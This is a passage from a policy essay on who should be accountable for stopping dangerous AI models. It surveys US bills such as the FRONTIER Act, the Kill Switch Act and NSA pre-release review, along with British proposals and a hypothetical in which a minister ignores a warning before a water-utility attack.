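In aviation, investigators publish the facts, and a parliament, employer or prosecutor decides what the people responsible deserve. Under the same arrangement for AI, investigators could discover a minister's negligence and decline to condemn her for it, which some people will find intolerable. The arrangement also depends on those other bodies doing their jobs, and no FAA official appears to have lost a post after the 737 MAX crashes.

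Even a statute doesn't fully protect investigators from dismissal. By law, a president can remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board only for cause, but Donald Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown had to sue over it.

### American bills to stop dangerous models

The most developed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes how the act would work.

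The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. If the assessors found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the final order renewable only if the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

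The threshold is high enough that a model able to cut off one city's water for nine days might not qualify. A single incident would have to threaten at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

The bill would make the commerce secretary clearly responsible, because no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. Congress would receive every order, and a report twice a year on how the secretary had used the power. But if the secretary did nothing about a referral, Congress would receive no order. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill's text, has the assessors refer the danger to the secretary "for consideration". It gives a developer 14 days to describe what it will do about an assessor's recommendations, and the assessor a week to say whether that is enough. The summary lists no similar deadline for the secretary.

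The bill could easily close this gap by requiring the secretary to answer each referral within a few days and to send Congress the refusals as well as the orders. This requirement would also matter in court, because an official told only to "consider" something keeps the discretion that protects the government from lawsuits.

Several other proposals would give the decision to someone else:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
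|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | In an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Before release | Introduced 10 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | In certain catastrophic emergencies | Announced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the announcement | In serious and immediate danger | Outline published 19 November |
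| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Before a near-term disaster on a scale like the FRONTIER Act's | Private draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of AI | Before development or release | In committee |

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the second. Developers would have to give the NSA their models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from slow officials, but an agency could also let a dangerous model through by not finishing its review, much as the director in the water utility example did.

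The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The homeland security department could then order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models. Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department act, and only if it persuaded a judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a department that would approve advanced models before release and could disable dangerous ones, according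 to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give Congress an unusually direct role. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start a compulsory testing programme, and companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, 2025, *S. 2938*). The department would also have to give Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). In September 2026, the senators were still pressing their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

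Officials could abuse a power to stop models. A commerce secretary might suspend a company that had annoyed the president, or spare one in which he had an interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on the company's chips. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, expiry dates and hearings would protect a company that had wrongly received an order, but they would do little to expose a secretary who wrongly spared one. This is another reason to make the secretary explain any refusals to issue orders.

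The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier federal draft the best so far but thought its broad override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. A federal official who neglects a danger has less chance of hiding it if state attorneys general are looking too. The FRONTIER Act would at least let them receive reports and sue companies. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

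Democrats won both chambers in November, so these bills are more likely to pass, but there is no consensus on what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January lapses with the old Congress and has to start again. Trump could veto any bill that does pass. Overriding a veto normally takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats have at least 259 and 56 seats, so they would need many Republican votes.

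British proposals are less advanced. Ministers have not published the bill that the Commons business committee wants. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2025 to create an AI Authority. Like most bills without the government's support, it did not become law.

### A warning that the minister ignores

In another version of the water utility case, the memo reaches the minister 18 days before the model's release. In it, the agency's head tells her that the model can attack the utility's control systems. The minister reads the memo, thinks the testers are being overcautious, and does nothing, not even tell the utility. After the release, criminals use the model to cut off the city's water.

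| Arrangement | What would be different | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer who reports to Parliament | Someone outside her department could raise the alarm | The officer can't make her act |
| Named owner | Everyone would know whose job it was to warn the utility | The owner might have no power over the release |
| Duty to reply | She would have to give reasons before the release | Her reasons might be bad |
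| Duty of candour | She couldn't lawfully hide the memo from an inquiry | The water would already be off |
| Independent investigation | Other ministries would learn from her mistake | She might face no consequences |
| Power to delay, with a duty to report | She couldn't claim that she had no power | She might still choose not to use it |

Only the chief risk officer, the named owner, the duty to reply and the power to delay could help before the attack. The duty to reply looks the most worthwhile, because it takes little effort and forces her to think about the memo while there is still time. It would work much better if she could also delay the release. Without that power, she could truthfully reply that the law left the decision to the company.

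Some of these arrangements would conflict. If the chief risk officer became the single person accountable for AI risk, the minister could forward the memo to the officer and consider her own duty done. The officer should therefore report on the minister's decision but never make it for her.

Independent investigators would want a minister's private office to speak freely about why nobody questioned her judgment. Staff would be less willing to do so if a prosecutor or disciplinary board could use what they said. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from criminal and disciplinary ones. A government could do the same by protecting what witnesses tell the investigators while leaving the original documents open to everyone. A court could then see the memo to the minister and her reply, but not a junior official's admission to investigators that he had been afraid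 to argue with her.

Together, two of the American bills would also leave it unclear who should act on a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary the only federal official who can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's recommendations would delay releases over some of the same dangers. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, the NSA could send its finding to the commerce secretary and wait while the secretary assumed the NSA was handling it, and the developer could release the model once the review period ran out.
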